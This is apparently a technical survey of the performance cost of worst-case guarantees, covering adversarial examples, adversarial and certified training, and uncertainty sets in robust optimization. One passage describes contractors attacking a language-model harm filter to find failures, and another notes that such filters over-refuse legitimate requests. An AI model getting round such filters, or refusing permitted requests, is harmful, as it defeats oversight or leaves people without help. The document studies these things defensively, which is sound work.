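# The performance cost of worst-case guarantees in training aligned models

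## What a worst-case guarantee is and how its cost is measured

A training algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters to lower its average loss, a number that measures the model's errors on a set of examples. A model trained this way can be right nearly all the time and still fail on particular inputs, including inputs chosen to make it fail. A worst-case guarantee is a commitment that the model will behave acceptably on every input in a stated set, however rare or contrived. Providing this guarantee usually involves a tradeoff. The model may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, need more computing power, or refuse requests it should have served.

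Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a simple image classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness scale, each in the direction that raised the error most, the error rate rose to 99%, although a person can still read the altered digits easily. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

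Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, want good worst-case behaviour because one failure of a powerful system may do irreversible damage. Paul Christiano has made this argument, and Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built an experiment around it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. The cost of a worst-case guarantee is part of the alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one.

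### Two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the expected loss L over examples drawn from a distribution D, where x is an input and y its correct label:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The worst-case version inserts an adversary between the data and the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

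$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each example, the inner maximization finds the change δ, within a set S of allowed changes, that raises the loss most. This maximization is called the adversary, whether or not a real attacker exists. Training then adjusts θ to lower the loss at those worst points. Problems of this min-max form have a long history in robust optimization, which Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald.

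For a neural network, the inner maximum has no formula, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The method nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has left the allowed set, and repeats. Training on the inputs that such an attack finds is called adversarial training.

In the second formula, the adversary takes the worst point near each example, but the objective still averages over examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) observes that this objective requires stable predictions around typical data rather than everywhere. A model can therefore score well on it and remain easy to break on a small share of inputs, which matters to anyone who fears a single catastrophe.

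### The set that defines the guarantee

The allowed changes to an input make up its uncertainty set, and the guarantee covers only that set. For images, researchers usually allow every pixel to change by at most a radius ε, written as a fraction of the 255 steps in the brightness scale. The same training method gives different results at different radii, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports accuracy for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 92.08% on unmodified images, 86.44% at a radius of 1/255, 80.44% at 2/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255.

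A guarantee is limited to certain kinds of change as well as to a certain size. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a guarantee against small pixel changes is unlikely to cover a rotated image, and it has no bearing on a backdoor planted during training. They also warn that proving a classifier stable does not prove it correct. A classifier that gives every image the same answer is perfectly stable but nearly useless. Researchers can check both properties on a test set, where they have the labels. After deployment nobody has the label, and an image that an attacker has already altered may come with a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

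### A linear example

A linear classifier with two input features is a useful example of how a worst-case guarantee can reduce performance, because its worst case can be calculated in one line. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the sum multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct.

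A linear rule with weights (2, −1) has a margin of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 on the input (1, 0.5) with label +1. If an adversary can move each feature by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to lower the first feature by ε, which takes 2ε off the margin, and raise the second by ε, which takes off another ε. The worst margin is therefore 1.5 − 3ε. A second rule, with weights (1, 0), ignores the second feature. Its clean margin is 1 and its worst margin is 1 − ε.

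| Weights | Clean margin | Worst margin at ε = 0.2 | Worst margin at ε = 0.6 | Radius at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The safer rule has a clean margin one third smaller than the first rule's, but it withstands the larger attack. Which rule is preferable depends on the expected attack radius. The two worst-case margins are equal at ε = 0.25, and below that radius the first rule has the larger margin even under attack.

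Doubling every weight doubles the margin without changing any prediction, so a smaller clean margin doesn't by itself mean lower accuracy. The safer rule loses accuracy on inputs that the first rule classifies correctly only because it uses the discarded feature. For example, the input (−0.1, −0.5), again with label +1, has a margin of 0.3 under the first rule and −0.1 under the second, so the safer rule misclassifies it even without an adversary.

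Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, the adversary subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin. That sum grows with the number of features, which is why small changes to many pixels could add up to a 99% error rate on the handwritten digits. The last column of the table is the clean margin divided by this sum, so rescaling the weights does not change it.

Protection against worst cases can also be excessive. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with a cruder penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which still applies when the model already classifies examples by a comfortable margin. On a multi-layer digit classifier, adversarial training at ε = 0.25 gave good results, but the cruder penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the model stuck at more than 5% error on its own training images. This is a small example of conservatism,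 which means giving up performance to protect against cases that cannot occur or that matter less than the performance lost.

### Bounds from attack and from proof

Deciding exactly whether a harmful point exists for a neural network is NP-complete (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*), so exact methods become impractical as networks grow. Researchers instead bound the worst case from above and below.

An attack supplies a lower bound. Whatever point it finds has a certain loss, and the worst loss in the set cannot be smaller than that. A proof supplies an upper bound. A program called a verifier computes a range that contains every output the network could produce over the set, for example by passing intervals through it layer by layer, and takes the worst value in that range. The range generally includes outputs that no real input would yield, so the bound overshoots. Writing L* for the true worst-case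 loss, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put the relation as

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L^{*} \;\le\; L_{\text{proof}}$$

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand term, while certified training lowers the right-hand term so that a verifier can later prove a guarantee about the finished model.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves correct classification throughout the uncertainty set. The true worst-case accuracy lies between robust accuracy, which a better attack might lower, and certified accuracy, which a tighter proof might raise.

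Melis and colleagues report all three for an adversarially trained network and for a certified one that learned partly from it. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the clean accuracy of the same seven-layer design after ordinary training. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
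| Ordinary | 91.27 | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| Certified | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |

The adversarially trained network's certified accuracy is zero because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within the time limit of 1,000 seconds each. The network might withstand every possible attack on 72% of the images or on far fewer, and we can't tell which from the table. For the certified network, the uncertainty is only 3.3 percentage points. Its robust accuracy is lower than the adversarially trained network's, so losing a further 9.5 points of clean accuracy gave it a proof of robustness but no better resistance to known attacks.

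### Empirical, probabilistic and deterministic guarantees

An empirical guarantee rests on the failure of attacks. To test how reliable that evidence is, Mądry and colleagues ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might still exist. Zhao adds that an attack may fail on an unsafe model because the attack is weak or because the model's gradients are misleading.

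A deterministic guarantee depends on a verifier that never approves an input whose uncertainty set contains a harmful point. Li and colleagues call such a verifier complete if it withholds approval only when a harmful point exists. An incomplete verifier may also withhold approval because its bound was too loose.

A probabilistic guarantee allows a small chance that the verifier is wrong, say one in a thousand. The usual method is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The adversary can still choose the worst point in the set, since the chance of error comes only from the random noise in the copies.

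Probabilistic robustness is a weaker guarantee than worst-case robustness. *PRBench* (2025) defines it as the probability that predictions remain correct under random changes to the input, so a model can score well and still fail on a few of those changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a compromise between average-case training, which is accurate but brittle, and worst-case training, which is overly conservative. In *PRBench*'s comparisons, methods that train for probabilistic robustness keep high accuracy on clean inputs but give up resistance to adversarial attacks.

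That sacrifice can be nearly total. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on random noise of the same size as their attack, and those classifiers still got 86% to 90% of adversarial examples wrong. An ordinary classifier got 89.4% wrong, and an adversarially trained one got 17.9% wrong. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an adversary chooses changes whose effects add up. Probabilistic robustness may be enough for a camera with a dusty lens, but it offers little protection against someone searching for inputs that cause failures.

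### Measuring the cost

To protect a model against worst-case inputs, a developer accepts some loss in the ordinary objective. For classifiers, this is usually a loss of clean accuracy, and its size depends on which ordinary model the robust one is compared with. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measures the accuracy gap using several choices of ordinary model. For 38 robust models on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the average gap was 29.5 percentage points against the best ordinary model on record and 17.5 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training. The first also includes the advantage of a better architecture, though a buyer choosing between finished products might care about that total gap.

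A single gap can also mislead because most methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against robustness, and the gap reflects only one choice of settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue for comparing methods along the Pareto front, the set of settings at which clean accuracy or robustness can improve only if the other gets worse. When they searched for that front, they often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, so some of the cost reported in earlier papers came from poor tuning.

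A worst-case guarantee can lower clean accuracy, require more training compute, inference compute and data, and make a model refuse more legitimate requests. Adversarial training uses extra compute because it runs an attack before every update, and a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks also had to be considerably larger. Randomized smoothing uses much of its extra compute at inference, since each certified answer requires many runs of the model.

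The experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows that a cost can appear on one measure and not on another. A language model continued short stories, and a second model filtered out any sentence in which a character got hurt. Contractors attacked the filter by hand and with software help, and the team retrained it on thousands of labelled attacks, so the method required extra data. The final filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters still preferred the filtered text in 49.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

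The quality score held up because the generator could try again. The filters rejected 50% to 60% of proposed sentences, so each accepted sentence took between two and two and a half attempts on average. The resulting guarantee was only empirical, and contractors using the software still found a new failure in the final filter about every 26 minutes. Trying again works for stories because one harmless sentence will do as well as another, but a person whose legitimate question a model refuses has no substitute question to offer. Over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, therefore needs to be measured separately.

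## How the shape of the uncertainty set determines the price of robustness

A linear classifier's margin falls so far under attack because the uncertainty set lets every feature take its worst value at once. A set that excluded such combinations would reduce the margin less. Robust optimization, the branch of operations research that deals with uncertain data, offers several such sets and formulas for the loss each one causes. Its usual examples are portfolios, antennas and road networks, but the calculation is the same as for the classifier. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) gave the field its name for the loss a planner accepts in return for protection, and proposed a set meant to reduce it.

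### The reserve that each set requires

A linear program chooses quantities x₁, …, xₙ that make a linear objective as good as possible within linear constraints. A typical constraint limits weight, money or material: the sum of the terms aⱼxⱼ may not exceed b. Suppose the planner knows each coefficient only approximately, as aⱼ = āⱼ + âⱼηⱼ. Here āⱼ is the expected value, âⱼ is the largest possible error, and ηⱼ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. To respect the limit for every combination of errors in an uncertainty set U, the planner must hold back a reserve equal to the most that the errors can add:

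$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j \;+\; \max_{\eta\in U}\sum_j \hat a_j\,\eta_j\,x_j \;\le\; b$$

The size of a term, dⱼ = âⱼ|xⱼ|, is the most its error can contribute. The reserve depends on these sizes and on the shape of the uncertainty set U.

The oldest shape is the box, in which each error can reach its limit regardless of the others. It dates to *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (Soyster, 1973). In the worst case, every error is at full size in the harmful direction, so the reserve is the sum of all the dⱼ. The adversary reduces the linear classifier's margin by the same sum, with the weights in place of x and ε in place of every âⱼ.

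Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, called Soyster's case extremely conservative, because coefficients don't normally all reach their worst values together. They preferred an ellipsoid, which limits the sum of the squared errors to Ω². A large error in one coefficient then leaves less room for errors in the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most that such errors can add is

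$$\max_{\sum_j \eta_j^2\le\Omega^2}\ \sum_j d_j\,\eta_j \;=\; \Omega\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

The square root makes the problem a conic quadratic program. Such programs are no longer linear, though good algorithms exist for large ones.

Bertsimas and Sim kept the box's limit on each coefficient and added a budget that limits the sum of the errors' absolute values to Γ, the protection level. In the worst case, the whole budget goes to the largest terms, so the reserve is the sum of the Γ largest dⱼ, plus a fraction of the next one if Γ is not a whole number. At Γ = 0 there is no protection, and at Γ = n the budgeted set is the box again.

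| Set | Errors allowed | Reserve | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | each between −1 and 1 | sum of all dⱼ | linear |
| Ellipsoid | squares sum to at most Ω² | Ω times the root of the sum of dⱼ² | conic quadratic |
| Budget | each between −1 and 1, absolute values sum to at most Γ | sum of the Γ largest dⱼ | linear |

It isn't obvious that the budgeted problem should stay linear. Which terms are the largest depends on x, and the planner has not chosen x yet. Writing a separate constraint for every possible group of 30 terms out of 100 would take about 3 × 10²⁵ constraints. Bertsimas and Sim avoided this with linear programming duality. For a fixed x, the reserve is the optimal value of a small linear program, which shares out a budget of Γ among the terms with at most one unit for each. Its dual is a minimization with the same optimal value:

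$$\min_{z,\,p\,\ge\,0}\ \Gamma z+\sum_j p_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad z+p_j\ge d_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

The variable z is a cutoff, and pⱼ is the amount by which term j exceeds it. With terms of size 5, 3 and 1 and Γ = 1.5, the reserve is 5 plus half of 3, or 6.5. The dual gives the same answer with a cutoff of 3, since 1.5 × 3 + (5 − 3) = 6.5.

For any z and p that meet the dual's conditions, Γz + Σpⱼ is at least as large as the true reserve. The planner can therefore put this expression into the original constraint and let the solver choose z and p along with x. This adds one variable per uncertain coefficient and a few more per constraint. The method also works when the decisions are whole numbers, as when choosing which items to pack, because the new problem is still an integer linear program.

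### The chance that the reserve is too small

The ellipsoid and the budgeted set both leave out errors that could occur. Their justification is a bound on how often the total error will exceed the reserve. Suppose the errors are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative by any given amount. The chance of violating the constraint is then at most

$$e^{-\Omega^2/2}\ \text{ for the ellipsoid,}\qquad e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}\ \text{ for the budget,}$$

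where n is the number of uncertain coefficients in the constraint. The planner does not have to know the distribution of the errors beyond that.

Both bounds come from one inequality about the total error T, the sum of the dⱼηⱼ. For any positive s, the chance that T exceeds a reserve t is at most the expected value of exp(sT) divided by exp(st). Independence turns that expected value into a product with one factor per coefficient, and symmetry keeps each factor below exp(s²dⱼ²/2). The best choice of s then gives

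$$P(T>t)\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2\sum_j d_j^2}\Big)$$

Substituting the ellipsoid's reserve for t gives exp(−Ω²/2). For the budgeted set, if the errors exceed the reserve, then a weighted sum of the ηⱼ must exceed Γ. The Γ largest terms each have weight 1, and every other term's weight is its size divided by the size of the smallest of those Γ terms. No weight is above 1, so the squared weights sum to at most n, and the same inequality gives exp(−Γ²/2n).

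Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in n coin tosses. The bound is close to exact when each error is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, which is the worst kind of symmetric error. For a 1% limit and a large n, the bound requires a protection level of about 1 + 2.33√n.

### One constraint with 100 uncertain terms

Suppose a constraint has 100 uncertain terms of size 1 and a planner accepts a 1% chance of violating it. The box needs a reserve of 100. For the ellipsoid, exp(−Ω²/2) = 0.01 gives Ω = 3.03, and the root of the sum of squares is 10, so the reserve is about 30.3. For the budget, exp(−Γ²/200) = 0.01 gives Γ = 30.3, so the reserve is the same. The sharper bound lowers the budget's reserve to 24.3.

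| Set and bound | Reserve |
|---|---|
| Box | 100 |
| Ellipsoid, exp(−Ω²/2) | 30.3 |
| Budget, exp(−Γ²/2n) | 30.3 |
| Budget, binomial bound | 24.3 |

The drop from 30.3 to 24.3 comes from the bound, not only from the shape of the set. When all terms are equal, the chance that the errors exceed a given reserve is the same whichever set produced it, so an ellipsoid with Ω = 2.43, which also gives a reserve of 24.3, is exactly as safe. Knowing more about the errors would lower the reserve further. For example, if each error were known to be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a reserve of about 13.4 would keep violations near 1%.

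The shape matters once the terms differ in size. If one term has size 50 and the other 99 have size 1, the box requires a reserve of 149, and the budget requires 50 + 29.3 = 79.3 under the simple bound. The ellipsoid requires about 155, more than the box, because it allows the large term an error three times its possible maximum. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's framework also covers intersections of sets, and keeping only the part of the ellipsoid inside the box reduces its reserve to about 78.5. The budget's main advantage over an ellipsoid restricted this way is therefore that the problem stays linear.

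The saving over the box also depends on the number of terms, n. The box's reserve grows in proportion to n, while the other sets' reserves grow in proportion to √n. With 10,000 equal terms, the box needs a reserve of 10,000 and the ellipsoid needs 303. With nine or fewer, the simple bounds at a 1% limit save nothing.

### What protection cost in worked problems

Bertsimas and Sim tested their set on a knapsack problem, in which a planner picks the most valuable collection of items that stays under a weight limit. Each of the 200 items could weigh up to 10% more or less than its listed weight. The best collection was worth 5,592 without protection and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. A protection level of about 37 kept the chance of exceeding the limit to at most 0.57% and lowered the value by only 1.54%, a loss nearly three quarters smaller than under full protection.

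In a portfolio problem from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, an investor divides one dollar among 150 stocks. The expected year-end value of a dollar in each stock rises evenly from $1.15 for the first to $1.20 for the last, while the possible error rises from $0.024 to $0.290. An investor who looks only at expected values puts everything in the last stock. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's simulations, where every return was at one end of its range, that investor lost 9% half the time. Optimizing against their ellipsoidal uncertainty set with Ω = 1.5 divided the dollar equally among all 150 stocks. The average year-end value was $1.18, and none of the 3,600 simulated portfolios gained less than 11%.

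With the budgeted set, moving from Γ = 40 to Γ = 45 lowered the expected return from 1.168 to 1.150 but raised the minimum return only from 1.125 to 1.127. The expected return drops suddenly because of how the data are built. At Γ = 40, the best plan spreads the money over all the stocks so that each can lose the same amount, about 0.001. If 40 of them do badly, the investor still has 1.168 − 0.041 = 1.127. Putting everything in the first stock guarantees about the same amount, 1.150 − 0.024. At a slightly higher Γ, the single stock has the better guarantee, so the optimizer moves all the money into it. The investor gives up 1.8 cents of expected return per dollar to raise the minimum by 0.2 cents, which looks like a clear case of conservatism.

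The antenna example in *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) shows a larger price of robustness and also a problem with measuring it. The designer sets the strengths of 40 ring-shaped elements so that the antenna responds to signals from one range of directions and as little as possible to the rest. The best design without protection against uncertainty had an unwanted response of 0.018, where the wanted response lies between 0.9 and 1. Protecting against an ellipsoidal uncertainty set raised the unwanted response to 0.065, and protecting against a box raised it to 0.110, so by the usual measure protection made the antenna several times worse.

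But no one can build the unprotected design exactly as specified. When random errors of up to 0.1% affected the strengths, its unwanted response jumped to between 97 and 536, while both protected designs barely changed. At errors of up to 2%, twenty times what Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had planned for, the ellipsoidal design still had an unwanted response of only about 0.07 and violated the other requirements slightly, while the box design violated none. The price of robustness compares a protected solution with an unprotected one evaluated on perfect data, so it overstates the real loss whenever the unprotected solution would fail in use.

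### When accepting risk saves little

PILOT4, from the public NETLIB collection of test problems, is a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Many of its coefficients are numbers like 8.598819, which nobody is likely to have measured to seven digits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that changing one constraint's coefficients by at most 0.01% could make the standard solution violate that constraint by as much as 450% of its required value. Under random errors of that size, the standard solutions to 13 of the 90 NETLIB problems they examined violated some constraint by more than 50%.

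Making these solutions robust to errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) call this small loss surprising in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. The box and the ellipsoid also gave similar results, since the loss was already too small for the more elaborate ellipsoid to reduce it much.

When Bertsimas and Sim allowed larger errors in PILOT4, of up to 2%, full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Lowering the protection level recovered little of that loss unless the planner accepted an unrealistically high chance of violating a constraint. They attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients, at most 29 per constraint. With so few errors, less of the total error cancels out.

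Two other features of the problem probably contribute. The uncertain coefficients in the constraint that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined range from 0.03 to 718. If one or two terms dominate a constraint, even a small Γ requires most of the safety margin that the full box would require. The probability bounds also apply to each constraint separately. A planner who wants at most a 1% chance of violating any constraint in the program, and divides that equally among 410 constraints, can allow each one only a 0.0024% chance. For a constraint with 29 uncertain coefficients, the simple bound then requires Γ ≈ 25, which is close to full protection.

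The knapsack result does not carry over to every problem, because that problem had a single constraint, many uncertain terms and item weights of similar size, all of which favour the budgeted set.

### Errors that an attacker coordinates

The smaller reserves under the ellipsoid and the budget depend on errors partly cancelling. An attacker who can set all the errors will make them add up instead. In the example with 100 terms, the total error is then 100 against a reserve of 24.3 or 30.3, so the constraint is certain to be violated. The 1% figure does not apply to this case, because the attacker's errors are neither independent nor symmetric.

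Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use their ellipsoid to calculate a reserve from a probability, and they are clear that it does not describe what can happen. If every error is either +1 or −1, the squares of n errors sum to n. With Ω = 6, the ellipsoid allows a sum of at most 36, so for more than 36 coefficients it contains no possible outcome. A solution may be feasible at every point of such an ellipsoid and still have no worst-case guarantee in the ordinary sense. They therefore restrict its use to cases where the planner has strong reasons to think that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare.

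Part of the budgeted set's guarantee does not depend on why the coefficients change. Bertsimas and Sim prove that the constraint holds with certainty as long as no more than Γ coefficients change, however badly they change within their ranges. If an attacker can alter at most five sensors, Γ = 5 gives full protection, and a higher Γ can reduce performance without adding protection. If the attacker can alter all n sensors, only Γ = n is safe, and the performance loss is the same as with the box.

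The portfolio result also depends on whether the stocks fall together. If all 150 have their worst year at once, the spread-out portfolio chosen at Γ = 40 returns about 1.014, while the single stock chosen at Γ = 45 returns 1.127. The extra protection at Γ = 45 looked wasteful because the simulated stocks moved independently, but it would be valuable in a crash that hit them all.

The same difference between noise and attack appeared in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers, and it is why the standard set of pixel changes for image classifiers is a box. Camera noise rarely changes every pixel in the harmful direction, but an attacker can. A set that left out the box's corners to preserve more performance would therefore give no guarantee against attacks that use them.

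Dependence between errors can also arise without an attacker. Bertsimas and Sim give a version for correlated data, in which a smaller number of independent sources drive the coefficients:

$$a_j=\bar a_j+\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{kj}\,\eta_k$$

The number gₖⱼ is the effect of source k on coefficient j. An interest rate, for example, might move many stock returns at once. The combined effect of source k is the sum of gₖⱼxⱼ over all j. The size of the source is the absolute value of that sum, and the reserve covers the Γ largest sources. The probability bounds still hold, with the number of sources K in place of n.

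Suppose 10 sources drive the 100 terms of the earlier example, and each source moves 10 terms together, so each has size 10. At a 1% limit, the simple bound gives Γ = 9.6 and a reserve of 96, and the binomial bound gives a reserve of about 82. With a single source, the reserve is 100, as for the box. Correlation can also reduce the reserve, because when a source raises some terms and lowers others, its effects partly cancel, and the planner can choose x to increase that cancellation. The sources must still be independent, so the correlated version gives no protection against someone who controls them all.

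### Solutions that use few of the uncertain numbers

Another weakness is that the bound depends on n, the total number of components. Poss (2013) argues in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty* that such bounds are too conservative for solutions with few nonzero components. A route may use only a few of the thousands of roads on a map, and errors on the unused roads can't affect its cost, but the standard method sets Γ from the total number of roads. Γ can then exceed the number of roads on the route, in which case the budgeted set gives the same answer as the box.

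Poss replaces the constant Γ with a budget that depends on the solution. If a route uses ‖x‖ roads and the planner accepts a probability p of exceeding the stated cost, the simple bound gives the budget

$$\gamma(x)=\sqrt{-2\ln(p)\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

The probabilistic guarantee is the same as before, and the performance loss is never greater. For p = 1%, a solution with 25 nonzero components needs a budget of 15.2, while a fixed budget for 2,500 possible components would be 152.

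On a map of Iowa with 2,684 road segments, Poss let the cost of each segment rise by as much as eight times its normal value. At a 1% risk, the fixed budget gave a guaranteed cost of 408% of the cheapest route's normal cost, the same as full protection. The variable budget gave 310%. Most of that improvement came from calculating the guarantee differently. When Poss kept the route chosen under the fixed budget and recalculated its guarantee with the variable budget, the guaranteed cost fell to 319%, so the route was much safer than the fixed budget had implied.

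Solving the variable-budget problem exactly took several minutes. A linear approximation to the budget took a few seconds and came within a percentage point of the exact result, at 311%. Across road maps and a network design problem, the reductions in cost ranged from under 1% to 40%. For the robust knapsack, whose solutions use a large share of the items, Poss's earlier paper *Robust combinatorial optimization with variable budgeted uncertainty* reports an average reduction of 18% in the price of robustness.

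A fixed budget can also be too large when the uncertain number is the amount of a resource. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2019) shows this for electricity grids with wind power. A grid can absorb only so much wind power. Beyond that point, a higher Γ doesn't change the generating schedule and only raises the calculated worst-case cost by the expense of switching off turbines. The paper's method first finds the range of wind power that can still affect the schedule, then protects against the worst case within it.

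In *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems*, Dokka and Goerigk (2017) compared six kinds of uncertainty set using traffic speeds collected on Chicago streets every 15 minutes for a day. They built the sets from half of the observations and tested the resulting routes on all of the observations. Box-shaped sets gave the best worst-case travel times but poor average times. Ellipsoids fitted to the data offered some of the best compromises. The budgeted set gave a poor tradeoff, and shrinking the box worked better, so Dokka and Goerigk advise against using budgeted sets for shortest-path problems.

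Dokka and Goerigk do not isolate the reason. Congestion tends to slow neighbouring streets together, which the fitted ellipsoid could represent and the budgeted set could not. Their protection levels also ranged from 5 to 100 streets, so the higher ones may have exceeded the number of streets in many routes, as in Poss's objection. The data cover a single day in one city, and they caution that other observations, such as a series of morning rush hours, might have a different structure.

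## Choosing the uncertainty set from data

For box, ellipsoidal and budgeted sets, the planner has to supply an expected value and a largest error for each coefficient, and a protection level that relies on the errors being independent. A planner with past observations can estimate these numbers from the data instead. A set fitted this way often leaves out combinations of values that a guessed set would include, so the robust solution gives up less performance. Its guarantee then usually depends on future cases resembling past ones, and how closely they must do so varies by method.

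### Sets built from hypothesis tests

*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) starts from a statistical test of whether a proposed distribution is compatible with a sample. The method collects every distribution that the test would not reject. For each weighted sum of the uncertain numbers, it finds a level that the sum exceeds with probability at most p under all of those distributions. The uncertainty set contains the points at which no weighted sum is above its level.

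The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the sample, any solution that satisfies the constraint throughout the set will satisfy it in use with probability at least 1 − p. It requires the observations to be independent draws from the distribution that will apply later, and the constraint to be linear or, more generally, concave in the uncertain numbers. Some of the tests also assume that the uncertain numbers are independent of each other, or that they take values only from a known, finite list.

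The set can contain less than a share 1 − p of the outcomes, because many outcomes outside it still satisfy the constraint. This is also why Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoid could give a valid probability guarantee while containing no possible outcome, and why Bertsimas and colleagues recommend the smaller sets.

The sample size N sets how many distributions survive the test. When there are finitely many outcomes with observed frequencies p̂ᵢ, Pearson's χ² test keeps the distributions q for which

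$$\sum_i \frac{(q_i-\hat p_i)^2}{q_i}\;\le\;\frac{c}{N}$$

where c is a constant from the χ² table. As N grows, only the true distribution remains, but the uncertainty set for the outcomes does not shrink to a point. More data removes doubt about the probabilities and leaves the randomness of the outcome itself.

The method can also reduce the performance lost when there are many constraints. Dividing the allowed risk equally among the 410 constraints of PILOT4 left each with almost none. Bertsimas and colleagues let the optimizer allow more risk on constraints where protection would reduce performance most. Choosing the split after seeing the data would normally invalidate the guarantee, so they prove a version that holds for all risk levels at once.

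### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction replaces the test with a ranking. In the split version described by Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, the planner fits a prediction model to one part of the data and measures its errors on another part, which has n observations. The set contains every outcome whose distance from the prediction is at most the k-th smallest of those errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the first 90 with probability 90%. In general,

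$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{outcome in set})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The lower bound requires only that the observations and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The upper bound also requires that no two errors tie. Neither bound depends on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the prediction model, although a poor model produces a large set. Johnstone and Cox measure distance in a way that accounts for correlation between errors, which makes the set an ellipsoid.

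Conformal sets are poorly suited to very rare failures. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 observations, because with fewer the formula requires an error larger than any observed, and the set has to include everything. A guarantee against a one-in-a-million failure needs at least 999,999. The probability is also an average over cases, so 90% coverage could mean 95% on common cases and 45% on the rarest tenth.

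A conformal set may also have the wrong shape for the decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that prediction sets are the right tool for someone who wants a high-probability guarantee on utility, provided that the set accounts for the decision. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) account for it by adjusting the flat faces of a set to minimize the worst-case loss of the resulting decision. When they chose the shape and size using the same data, the set was too small and its coverage could fall below the 90% target. Setting the size on fresh data restored the coverage with little increase in loss.

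In their experiments, two rival methods often produced sets with smaller volume, but those sets did not consistently lower the worst-case cost. A set with small volume can still extend furthest in the direction that harms the decision most.

### Fitting a budgeted set to observed scenarios

Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, look for the budgeted set that best represents a list of observed cost vectors. Planning against the list directly is NP-hard for most combinatorial problems, but a problem that can be solved in polynomial time without uncertainty can still be solved in polynomial time with a budgeted set.

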